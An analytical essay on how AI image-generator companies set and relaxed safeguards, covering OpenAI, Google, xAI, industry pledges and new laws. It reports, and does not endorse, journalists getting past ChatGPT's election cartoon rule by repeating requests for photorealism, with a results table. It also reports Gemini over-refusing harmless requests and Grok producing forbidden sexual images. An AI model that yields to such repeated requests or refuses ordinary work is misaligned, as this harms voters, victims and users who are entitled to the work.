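Jang's essay supports three of the possible explanations. Her example of the request to make someone heavier shows that over-refusal had become a problem for the company. She credited the change partly to "more precise technical levers". OpenAI (2025) likewise wrote in the new generator's system card addendum that it had benefited from existing safety systems and lessons learned from DALL·E and Sora.

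But the same addendum weakens the technical explanation, because OpenAI also described new risks. DALL·E was a diffusion model, while the new generator was autoregressive, which means it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. It was also built into the chat model. OpenAI said that this gave it abilities its earlier generators had lacked. The company was therefore relaxing its rules just as its tool became more capable, so it needed better filters just to maintain the same level of protection.

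In *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, The Decoder suspected that Jang's explanation was incomplete. It pointed to xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and to growing hostility in American politics to content moderation and pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". Donald Trump had returned to the presidency two months earlier.

The case that xAI influenced OpenAI looks weak. In January 2025 Grok had under 2% of American chatbot app users, so the looser rival in the two-company game had few customers for OpenAI to win back. Grok had also been generating images of politicians since August 2024, seven months before OpenAI loosened its rules. OpenAI may have feared future losses, but its staff would then probably have said something that suggested it, and neither Jang nor the addendum mentions a competitor.

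Competition for attention is a likelier motive. Jang reported that Sam Altman advertised the launch as "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom". Pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread widely within days. OpenAI blocked the names of individual artists but allowed the styles of studios, according to The Decoder. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* reports that the generator helped bring millions of new users to ChatGPT. A stricter version might also have attracted many of them, since the pictures were better than before, but a tool that often refuses requests draws less attention.

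Only the timing supports the political explanation, but it can't be ruled out, because no company would want to announce that it had changed its rules to please a government. There was also a cultural complaint that had little to do with party politics. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a comment on Jang's essay, Willison (2025) recalled that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, he felt San Francisco's values were being pushed on the whole world. He thought the growing number of developers had already ended that, but still found it reassuring that the leading lab was relaxing its rules.

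Over-refusal is therefore the best-supported reason for the change, followed closely by a desire for a popular launch. Better filters made the change easier to defend, but that doesn't prove they caused it.

### What ChatGPT allows now

OpenAI has tightened some rules since then, even though looser rivals were available. During the 2026 midterm campaign, standard ChatGPT responded to requests for photographs of election fraud with drawings. The rules on real people are still strict enough to annoy some artists. *Feature Request*, a post by tong-118 on OpenAI's developer forum, asked for an exception that would separate traditional fine art from photorealistic pictures of public figures.

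OpenAI's September 2026 generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, can make more convincing fakes than its predecessors. OpenAI says its policies prohibit political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people. The company checks requests, uploads and results, and also analyses a request and an uploaded picture together for signs of a malicious edit. Images 2.6 followed on 4 November with faster generation and animated pictures, and OpenAI published a system card for that version too, as its *Deployment safety* page shows. These measures do not restore DALL·E 2's blanket ban on famous people.

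OpenAI's test of the previous version, Images 2.0, shows how much its technical control had improved. Its staff wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the standard mode made 3,112 pictures, and an AI grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The check on prompts caught 77.2% of those 685, and the check on images caught 87.3%. Both checks missed 27 pictures, compared with about 20 if they had failed independently. Each check caught most of the pictures the other missed, and 99.1% of the prompts had a safe outcome.

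The figures for Images 2.5 are similar. OpenAI's main model showed a forbidden picture in 1.09% of tests overall and in 0.35% of tests on political content. The test prompts were meant to be difficult, so rates in ordinary use should be lower.

NewsGuard's test in October 2026 is hard to reconcile with this. The same generation of ChatGPT's image tool made 16 of the 20 compromising pictures of real candidates that NewsGuard requested, all against OpenAI's rules. Twenty requests on one narrow subject can't refute an average over many subjects, but a gap between 80% and less than 1% means that NewsGuard found a problem that OpenAI's tests with political prompts missed. The company's scores therefore don't prove that looser rules have had no downside.

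A small failure rate matters more at a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with its tools, nearly 300 times as many as when the waiting list ended. If one in a million were a harmful fake of a real person, that would be 4,000 such images a week.

### Google's pause and its return to real people

Google was the most cautious at first and did not release Imagen to the public in 2022. By February 2024 it had released image generation in its Gemini chatbot. Users soon posted pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms, and complained that Gemini refused to draw white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

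Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who explained the decision, described two mistakes. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, much as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2's firefighters, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. When Google let users generate pictures of people again that August, starting with paying customers, it still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of children.

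User complaints and politics explain Google's pause better than competition does, since a looser rival gives a company no reason to withdraw a product. Much of the anger came from conservatives, including Elon Musk, who accused Google of political bias. But the historical pictures were wrong, so Google had reason to act regardless of who complained. The episode also shows that complaints about over-caution can lead a company to offer less, at least for a while.

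Google then loosened its rules. The Tow Center found that by October 2025 Gemini was drawing realistic public figures. The timing fits competition with OpenAI much better than competition with xAI, because Grok had been drawing politicians for over a year, while OpenAI had allowed public figures for seven months and had gained a great many users. Neowin dates the start of Google's Nano Banana series of image models to September 2025, weeks before the Tow Center's test.

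If Google was following OpenAI, a looser release norm spread from one careful company to another. This would be more worrying than xAI's influence, because a company that copies the leader can say it is as responsible as anyone else. But the evidence for this is mostly timing. Google may have decided independently that its ban on public figures was too broad, or it may have come to trust its filters more, as Jang said OpenAI had.

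Google still forbids explicit pictures, and it has since released newer models, including Nano Banana 2 in early 2026. Evidence about its limits on images of real people in 2026 comes mainly from tests. In WIRED's test in June, Gemini accepted a prompt that ChatGPT refused. Google, which kept its image generator from the public in 2022, is now less strict than OpenAI on some requests.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

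OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most dangerous abilities of its models, that a rival's carelessness could change its own safeguards. The clause applies to severe harms, not to rules on image content. OpenAI defines a severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

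The clause applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities of this kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

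The argument for loosening safeguards when a rival's are looser depends on where refused users go. In an invented example, 100 people want dangerous help and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If all 90 get the same help from a careless rival, all 100 succeed, and OpenAI could relax without making anything worse. But if a third of those refused give up instead of switching, 10 succeed with OpenAI and 60 with the rival, for a total of 70. If OpenAI then relaxes so that it stops only 50, 50 succeed directly and about 33 through the rival, for a total of about 83. Relaxing is therefore harmless only when switching is so easy that nearly everyone who is refused does it.

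Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line when the framework came out. The worry is that other developers could loosen their safeguards until they are only slightly stricter than those of the least careful one. The last condition limits the damage, because two companies that both follow such a clause can't undercut each other if each must stay stricter than the other. It doesn't protect against a third company that has made no such promise.

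A less noticed passage, which may matter more, covers how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group also considers the risk already created by other companies' models. This passage doesn't include the clause's conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival, so a lax competitor could affect OpenAI's decisions without anyone invoking the clause.

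The 2025 revision also made the clause less relevant to image generators. OpenAI removed persuasion, the ability to change people's minds, from the risks the framework covers because it didn't fit the new criteria. Political fakes now fall under OpenAI's usage policies. The framework applies to image generators mainly because of biological risks. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0, a bioweapons expert judged that a few of its pictures, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI therefore gave the generator the protections it requires for models with high biological capability, and kept them for Images 2.5.

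In one respect, competition could weaken image rules more easily than weapons rules. If OpenAI relaxes its limits on deepfakes because of a rival, the framework doesn't require it to confirm what the rival did, give that as the reason, or remain stricter than the rival, and Jang's essay was voluntary.

The clause very probably still stands. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, and still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it judged its new Astra model by the framework's thresholds and linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September,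 describes a further framework as work in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds stricter reviews of models before each stage of their use.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. It would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. The company blamed the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation.

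OpenAI's conduct later that year was more cautious than its clause required. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it paused the training of its most capable models, which weakened its competitive position, without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for common standards, so that companies which take more precautions don't fall behind. The two-company game predicts this of a company that would rather be careful but would lose too much ground by being careful alone. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the standards, and their proposal was about superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Google has a comparable agreement with xAI about pictures of real people.

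## Which safeguards have spread without a law?

Image companies have adopted some safeguards without a law requiring them, though OpenAI, Google and xAI have no agreement about pictures of real people. Several companies publish documents on their models' risks, the largest put hidden marks in their images, and dozens of technology companies have signed pledges on child safety or elections. Practices like these spread fairly easily because they turn few paying customers away. Rules that make a generator refuse or alter requests have spread much less, and no rival is known to have copied OpenAI's newest such rule, which covers election pictures.

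### System cards

OpenAI published a risk document with DALL·E 2 and has published system cards for most of its image generators since. Google publishes shorter model cards for its Gemini image models. The practice has also spread to open-weight developers such as Black Forest Labs, which describes its safety training and outside testing for FLUX.2. Others disclose far less. HiDream-O1-Image's developers wrote one sentence about removing inappropriate training pictures, and Midjourney's guidelines list what users may not make but include no test results.

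Writing a card can improve a product because somebody has to test the model to fill it in. OpenAI, for example, gave Images 2.0 stricter protections because of its biological test results. Companies have copied the practice of publishing cards, but each chooses its own test requests, and they haven't agreed on what to measure. OpenAI reports how often the outcome was safe under its own rules, while Black Forest Labs reported failures relative to its worst competitor, so a reader with both documents can't tell which generator is safer.

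### Marks that show an image is AI-made

Provenance marks have spread furthest among the biggest companies, and the two most important kinds are C2PA records and SynthID watermarks. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to the image file. Software can read the record, which shows where the image came from, and the signature reveals tampering. Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the picture itself, which people can't see but a detector can.

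OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024, according to OpenAI (2024). Two years later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that images from ChatGPT and its developer tools would carry SynthID, Google's watermark, and previewed a public website for checking whether an image came from OpenAI. Google applies SynthID to all its generative products and helped develop C2PA, as Bernard reported. Meta said in February 2024 that it would label images from leading AI tools by looking for the industry's invisible markers, according to Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024).

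A screenshot loses the signed record because it is a new file. OpenAI says SynthID can survive screenshots and other changes, which is why it uses both marks. But it gives no figure for how often either mark survives ordinary sharing, and Bernard notes that OpenAI admits in the FAQ for its checking tool that a determined person can remove them. People who run open-weight models at home don't have to add a mark at all.

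A mark is also useless unless somebody checks for it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of fake images come from generators that add marks, 60% of those marks survive sharing, and half the platforms check for them. Viewers would then get a warning on 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%, of the fakes. Even if nearly all developers added marks, most fakes could still go unlabelled.

The last step, checking images for marks, is currently the weakest. The Brennan Center's Abdiaziz Ahmed asked chatbots whether fake election images were authentic, and most got it wrong even when they had made the image themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A follow-up test after California began requiring marks had similar results, and most chatbots weren't looking for the marks, according to Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images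 Despite New Law* (2026).

Google's Gemini put a visible watermark on its images in the spring of 2026 but no longer did so in October, Ahmed found. A visible mark warns viewers without special software, but it also spoils the picture for the customer, which may be why Google dropped it and kept the hidden one.

### The child-safety commitments

In April 2024 two American non-profits, Thorn, which builds tools against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, announced commitments for generative AI. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Midjourney and xAI were not among them. The companies promised to keep child abuse images out of their training data, test whether their models could produce such images, host models responsibly and report on their progress. Thorn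 published early progress reports for Civitai and Metaphysic, based on what the companies told it.

These commitments covered every stage from training to hosting, so they suited open-weight developers better than a promise to filter requests would have. It is harder to show that they changed products, because Stability AI had already cleaned its training data in November 2022, citing child abuse, and OpenAI had filtered sexual content since DALL·E 2. Grok, whose developer was not among the first signatories, later generated an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days. The pledge may explain some of the difference, but companies that already took the problem seriously were also the most likely to sign.

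### The Munich accord on election fakes

On 16 February 2024, twenty companies signed an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference. They promised "reasonable precautions" against AI fakes that trick voters, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The number of signatories later rose to 27. The conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI and X, but not Midjourney or xAI.

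TribLive reported that the companies promised only to try to detect and label deepfakes, share good practice and respond proportionately, not to ban or remove deepfakes. The accord's vagueness probably helped it win so many signatures. Many signatories had already announced measures that it covered, such as OpenAI's ban on using its tools for political campaigning.

The accord's definition of deceptive content also left a gap. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* covers convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders", and false information about when, where and how to vote. A realistic picture of an unnamed man stuffing a drop box arguably falls outside that definition. Microsoft signed the accord, but when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested its Image Creator weeks later, the tool handled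 such scenes of fraud worse than any other type of image tested.

*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) gives the best account of what signatories did next. The companies had three chances to report on the accord's eight commitments. About 85% answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner, fewer than half gave an update for the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Only six, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, responded all three times. The average report covered about two thirds of the commitments.

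Even these figures are generous, because the Brennan Center relied on the companies' own accounts. The accord set no common measures and gave outsiders no right to check. Stability AI cited its membership of a content-authenticity group without naming anything it had done there. Signing the accord evidently didn't commit X to much. It told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, and in the same year it launched an image generator that drew Trump and Harris holding firearms.

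An expert quoted in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* thought that attention from campaigners, governments and researchers before the 2024 vote had mattered. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI fakes had changed the result of a major election, but this finding is weak support for the accord because the fakes might have been ineffective anyway.

The accord was written for 2024 and had limited influence on the 2026 campaign. In March 2026, Sen. Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, including Midjourney and xAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). He called the accord and C2PA some of the "only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms, though no substitute for federal law (Warner, 2026). In June, 24 civil-society groups asked companies to commit or recommit to the accord for future elections. According to Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), several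 platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half.

### OpenAI's cartoon rule

OpenAI went beyond the accord in one respect. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, it announced that ChatGPT would produce cartoon-style drawings when asked for pictures of election interference or pictures that might discourage voting. OpenAI wanted to make it harder to pass off an invented scene as evidence while leaving room for satire and commentary. Using a cartoon to interfere with an election still breaks its rules.

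Drawing a cartoon instead of refusing is a sensible way to deal with over-refusal. A filter can't distinguish a satirist from a fraudster when either asks for a picture of dumped ballots. Refusing would leave the satirist with nothing, while a cartoon gives him most of what he wanted and is nearly useless to the fraudster as fake proof. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, said the goal was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" and called the rule a layer of friction.

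Journalists soon tried to get past the rule by asking again for a realistic version. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, succeeded at the first follow-up. The Italian site behind Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT usa i cartoon per limitare i deepfake AI sulle elezioni* needed a third request. Tom's Guide failed, and Clubic summarised tests by the technology sites CNET and Next with mixed results:

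| Tester | Scene | Result after asking for realism |
|---|---|---|
| CNET | Immigration agents at an American polling place | Drawing |
| CNET | A voting machine recording the wrong choice | Drawing |
| Tom's Guide | Mail ballots stuffed into a drop box | Drawing |
| Next | Riot police blocking a French polling station | Drawing |
| Next | A ballot box stuffed in a French town hall | Photorealistic |
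| Pearl | Ballots dumped outside a church in Minnesota | Photorealistic |
| Punto Informatico | A voting machine recording the wrong choice | Photorealistic on the third request |

The rule held in four of seven cases, and seven is too few to estimate a failure rate. Punto Informatico's second request also produced a drawing, and Tom's Guide gave up after its second, so the rule might have failed in some of those four cases if the testers had kept asking. The rule would be better at stopping a person who acts on impulse than one who keeps asking.

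A rule that turns photographs into cartoons has two other gaps. NewsGuard's test in the same month showed a weakness with named candidates. The rule also doesn't address propaganda that has no need to look real. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that users whom OpenAI linked to a Chinese government contractor asked ChatGPT for comic strips about data centres and electricity prices, then posted them on X through accounts that were probably fake. The rule would not have stopped them, because they were already asking for cartoons.

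Still, the rule was an improvement. In the Brennan Center's first round of tests, ChatGPT's fast mode removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo when asked, although a slower version had refused. Ahmed reported that by October the fast mode drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused.

Rivals did not follow. The Brennan Center's October retest, which Pearl quotes, found that Gemini and Meta AI had made convincing fakes easier to create and that the others had changed little. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on voting by mail that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Grok's reply to the testers was that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. Chatbots' accounts of their own rules are unreliable, but this one is consistent with the images Grok produced in earlier tests.

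Google's safeguards differed from ChatGPT's but were not uniformly weaker. Gemini flatly refused to depict dumped ballots, a request ChatGPT eventually fulfilled for Pearl. Clubic notes that Google's election policy mentions extra protections against misleading images without explaining them. Runway, which also makes image and video generators, quietly replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put them back when the testers uploaded the result and asked it to. A user could presumably have a competitor alter one of ChatGPT's cartoons in the same way.

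Competitors had only two weeks to copy the rule before the vote, so its failure to spread is weak evidence about its merits. A better test will be whether OpenAI keeps the rule after the elections, a question Punto Informatico's reporter also raised, and whether a competitor adopts it before the next ones.

### How practices pass between companies

The two-company game, in which a company stayed careful only if the penalty for a loose release was above 25, helps explain which safeguards spread. If an invisible watermark costs 1 and drives no users away, a penalty just over 1 is enough to make a company keep it. A ban on pictures of politicians may cost only slightly more to build, but it sends some users to a rival, so the penalty would have to be larger.

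Standards bodies work best for practices such as marking generated images. Each company that adopts a marking standard makes it more useful to the others, because social networks have more reason to build a reader for a mark that many generators use, and developers have more reason to add a mark that many networks read. A company gets no such technical benefit when another starts refusing requests.

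Suppliers can pass on safeguards, as Google did when it provided OpenAI with SynthID. They can also fail to, as when X and StarryAI offered other companies' models with few or no working limits. Warner asked companies to require provenance marks in their licences, so that anyone who resells a generator has to keep them. This could reach many small apps at once if suppliers check that resellers comply.

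Staff who move to a new lab bring their knowledge, but not necessarily the old lab's policies. Researchers who led work on Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs, which supplied X with an image generator that had few restrictions and later put much more effort into securing FLUX.2. The same people were involved throughout, so the change must have come from something else, perhaps experience or pressure.

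Joint pledges like the Munich accord mostly record what their signatories already do, although they give critics a text to cite. Customers can exert more pressure than pledges do, but in the clearest case, Civitai's ban on models of real people, the pressure came from payment companies and the law. Ordinary users have tended to ask for fewer limits.

Press tests seem the most likely cause of product changes, though the evidence is mostly timing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found in March 2024 that Midjourney failed on 65% of 40 election requests, which covered voting fraud and intimidation as well as Biden and Trump. Dawn's *AI tool creates deceptive Biden, Trump images, tests show* reports that in a test published in June, after companies had pledged to block fakes of the two candidates, Midjourney failed in 40% of cases, against about 3% for ChatGPT. The two tests may have used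 different requests, so the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI's fixes in 2026 also came after the Brennan Center published the company's failures. But Google and Meta loosened their tools despite facing the same published tests, so bad publicity seems to work only on companies already inclined to respond.

### Why agreement is widest on child abuse images

Almost no company defends generating sexual images of children. Even xAI, which had the loosest limits of any major company, calls protecting children "non-negotiable" and forbids such images in its terms.

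Companies have little to lose commercially by agreeing to block child sexual abuse images. These images are illegal in most countries and have no legitimate market, so a strict rule turns away hardly any lawful customers. The penalty for failure is also severe. Companies can learn from established organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and Black Forest Labs gained access to its specialised tools by joining.

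Public figures are different because a fake of a politician can be satire, commentary or fraud, and viewers may not be able to tell which from the picture alone. Adult content is lawful in many countries, and companies disagree about whether to sell it, as Grok's Spicy mode showed. Some customers will pay for image generators that allow either kind of content.

However, companies' agreement on child abuse images is much clearer in their rules than in their results. Grok made such images even though xAI's terms prohibit them. Outside researchers can hardly compare other generators, because making the test images is a crime in many countries. The safeguard that companies agree on most is therefore among the hardest for the public to check.

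### Would uniform rules give a few firms too much say?

A serious objection to wanting every company to adopt the same rules is that a handful of firms run the generators most people use. If those firms all refused the same pictures, their shared view of good taste or acceptable politics would in practice decide what most people could make. When their rules differ, a user whom one company wrongly refuses, such as a satirist, can try another, but so can a harasser whom OpenAI refuses.

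The objection is strongest in politics, where companies have their own interests. Bernard points out that conservatives already accuse AI companies of bias, and that Donald Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, with prison even over a politically neutral donation to election offices. A company under such pressure might adjust a shared rule to please whoever is in power. *Don't Panic Yet* also argues that alarm about AI distracts from larger threats to elections, such as voter disenfranchisement. If so, a broad ban on political pictures may prevent too little harm to justify the speech it blocks.

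It has much less force against the practices that have spread. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from making a picture, although anonymous critics of a government may have good reason to worry about signed records. A ban on sexual images of children suppresses no legitimate speech, and a rule against undressing a stranger in a photograph suppresses very little. The cartoon rule is a harder case because photographic satire is a real art form, but users can still make the same point with a drawing. Verified Voting suggested a similar fallback for campaign material, asking developers that won't restrict it to at least label it as AI-made.

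## Can law hold every company to the same minimum?

A company can drop a voluntary safeguard at any time, as Google did with the visible watermark on Gemini's pictures. Since 2025, governments have made a few safeguards compulsory. By December 2026 the United States, Britain and the European Union all had laws against sexual images of children and against intimate images of real people made or shared without their consent. The EU also required generators to mark their pictures as AI-made. Each company still decides for itself how to handle most other content.

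Some of these laws apply to the person who shares a picture, some to the website that hosts it, and only a few to the company that made the generator.

| Law | Who must obey | What it requires | Since | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish images, and platforms that host users' posts | No publishing of intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2025 for publishers, May 2026 for platforms | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Fines for platforms |
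| Minnesota's "nudification" ban | Websites and software developers | No letting users turn a real person's photo into a realistic nude | 1 August 2026, but a court suspended it on 2 October | $500,000 |
| EU AI Act, ban on intimate fakes | Companies that offer or use AI systems | No systems that make such images without consent, or sexual images of children | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales |
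| EU AI Act, marking duty | Companies that offer generators | A machine-readable mark on AI-made content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older generators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales |
| Intimate-image offences (England and Wales) | Individuals | No sharing, making or requesting intimate fakes without consent | 2024 for sharing, 2026 for making and requesting | Two years in prison for the most serious sharing |
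| Online Safety Act (UK) | Platforms and search engines | Reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it | March 2025 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

### Duties on people who share and sites that host

Under the Take It Down Act, a woman whose fake nude is on a large social network can ask the platform to remove it without suing anybody, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise a platform that ignores her. In January 2026, when a group of attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok, the North Carolina Department of Justice pointed out that the Act's removal duty would soon apply to X.

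The act does little about the image generators themselves. X has to remove the pictures that Grok posts because X hosts them, but Stability AI has nothing to remove because it doesn't host what people make with Stable Diffusion at home. The victim also has to find the picture before she can ask for its removal, which is hard when classmates pass it around in a private chat.

Britain has a similar gap. The media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. Ofcom could pursue X for spreading illegal images, but in early February it explained that it could not investigate how xAI's standalone Grok service created them, because the act did not cover every kind of chatbot. The government promised to close the gap. Britain's criminal law is broader in one respect, since it counts a picture of someone in their underwear as intimate.

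### Europe's rules for the generator itself

The EU's new ban on AI apps that undress people applies to the company that offers the generator. Spain proposed it after the Grok scandal, according to OKdiario's *El día 2 la UE prohíbe las apps que desnudan con IA*, and the European Parliament and the member states approved it in June 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", so lawmakers had targeted the technology.

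*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, treats apps built to undress people differently from general image generators. Nobody may offer an undressing app unless it reliably obtains the consent of the person shown. A company may offer a general generator, such as ChatGPT or Grok, unless users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

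The regulation's introduction lists example safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts, checking finished pictures and detecting abuse. OpenAI had most of these in place for DALL·E 2 in 2022. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely.

This test is the closest any law comes to requiring companies to match a leader's safeguards. If OpenAI shows that a better filter works, a competitor's older filter may no longer be adequate. The word "demonstrably" also means that measured results matter, so a company with a strict policy and a weak word filter shouldn't pass. The law firm William Fry, in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), thinks a company would struggle to rely on its terms of use alone. Stability AI's first licence, which made ethical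 use the user's responsibility, would therefore have been a poor defence.

The regulation doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, however. OpenAI's generator showed a forbidden picture in about 1% of the company's own difficult tests, and it is unclear whether that is low enough under the law. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

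Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. For small firms, the limit is whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with sales of €5 million would risk at most €350,000. This is fair to small businesses, but it means that newcomers risk smaller fines than established companies.

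The ban would also miss most of what Grok produced in January 2026. It covers realistic depictions of explicit sexual activity and of genitals, the pubic area, the anus, bare buttocks and bare female breasts, but not realistic pictures of partly nude people that show none of these. AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted large numbers of pictures of people in bikinis and underwear, and a company could probably still offer a tool that makes those. The women shown would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection.

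The AI Act makes it compulsory to mark AI-generated images, which had been voluntary. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the duty has applied to new generators since 2 August 2026 and older ones had until 2 December. Simple edits, such as correcting a photo's brightness, don't need a mark.

Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally has a separate duty to say that it is AI-made. But OKdiario reports that social networks can decide how and when to show users the information in a hidden mark. The duty on generators therefore doesn't ensure that anybody checks for marks.

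### What American states can do

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU ban, so states have tried to ban nudification technology themselves. Minnesota's law was the first in the country to do so, and lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1. It prohibits websites and developers from letting users create a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original photo of an identifiable person didn't show, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*.

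xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The federal trial judge, Donovan Frank, refused twice to block it. In his September ruling, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he found that the company had waited too long to claim an emergency and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. In December 2026 the strictest American law on image generators therefore had no force.

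Virginia and Oregon avoided this problem by using their existing general consumer protection laws. On 23 November 2026 their attorneys general sued SpaceX, xAI's parent, in separate state courts. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), the company promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people without their consent, including children. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the missing safeguards were "considered a feature, not a bug".

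In its complaint, Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that people couldn't use them for sexualised images, and that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards", as quoted in AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses*. If a court accepts this, a release norm that companies adopted voluntarily would become evidence against a company that ignored it. Virginia also cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or "girl" mean someone is underage.

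FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports Virginia's further allegations that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits while xAI trailed its rivals, and that the safety team had two or three people before Grok Imagine launched. The state also says that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house in late 2025, but that police could not at first use over 90% of them because xAI had left out basic user and location data. SpaceX denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet tested these claims.

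Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, along with refunds, the company's profits and a court order. The $530 million SpaceX set aside for Grok's legal liabilities would cover 212,000 violations at that rate, and Virginia counts about 6.4 million X accounts in the state. Courts rarely award the maximum, and the judge would first have to decide what counts as one violation. But more states could sue, and SpaceX already faces over a dozen suits by individuals, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*.

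Consumer protection law has a weakness as a minimum standard because it mainly punishes false promises. X and xAI had promised "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. A company that promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, even though its product might be worse.

Since 1 January 2026, California has instead required companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued over this law too, and a judge refused to suspend it because the company hadn't shown it was likely to win, according to The American Bazaar. The law doesn't require companies to clean their training data, but outsiders may learn more about data that companies have mostly kept secret.

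### Did official pressure change Grok?

The Grok scandal is the best test of enforcement so far, because several governments acted within weeks and the product changed more than once.

| Date in 2026 | What governments and courts did | What happened with Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Regulators in India and Britain had already demanded action or explanations | X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users |
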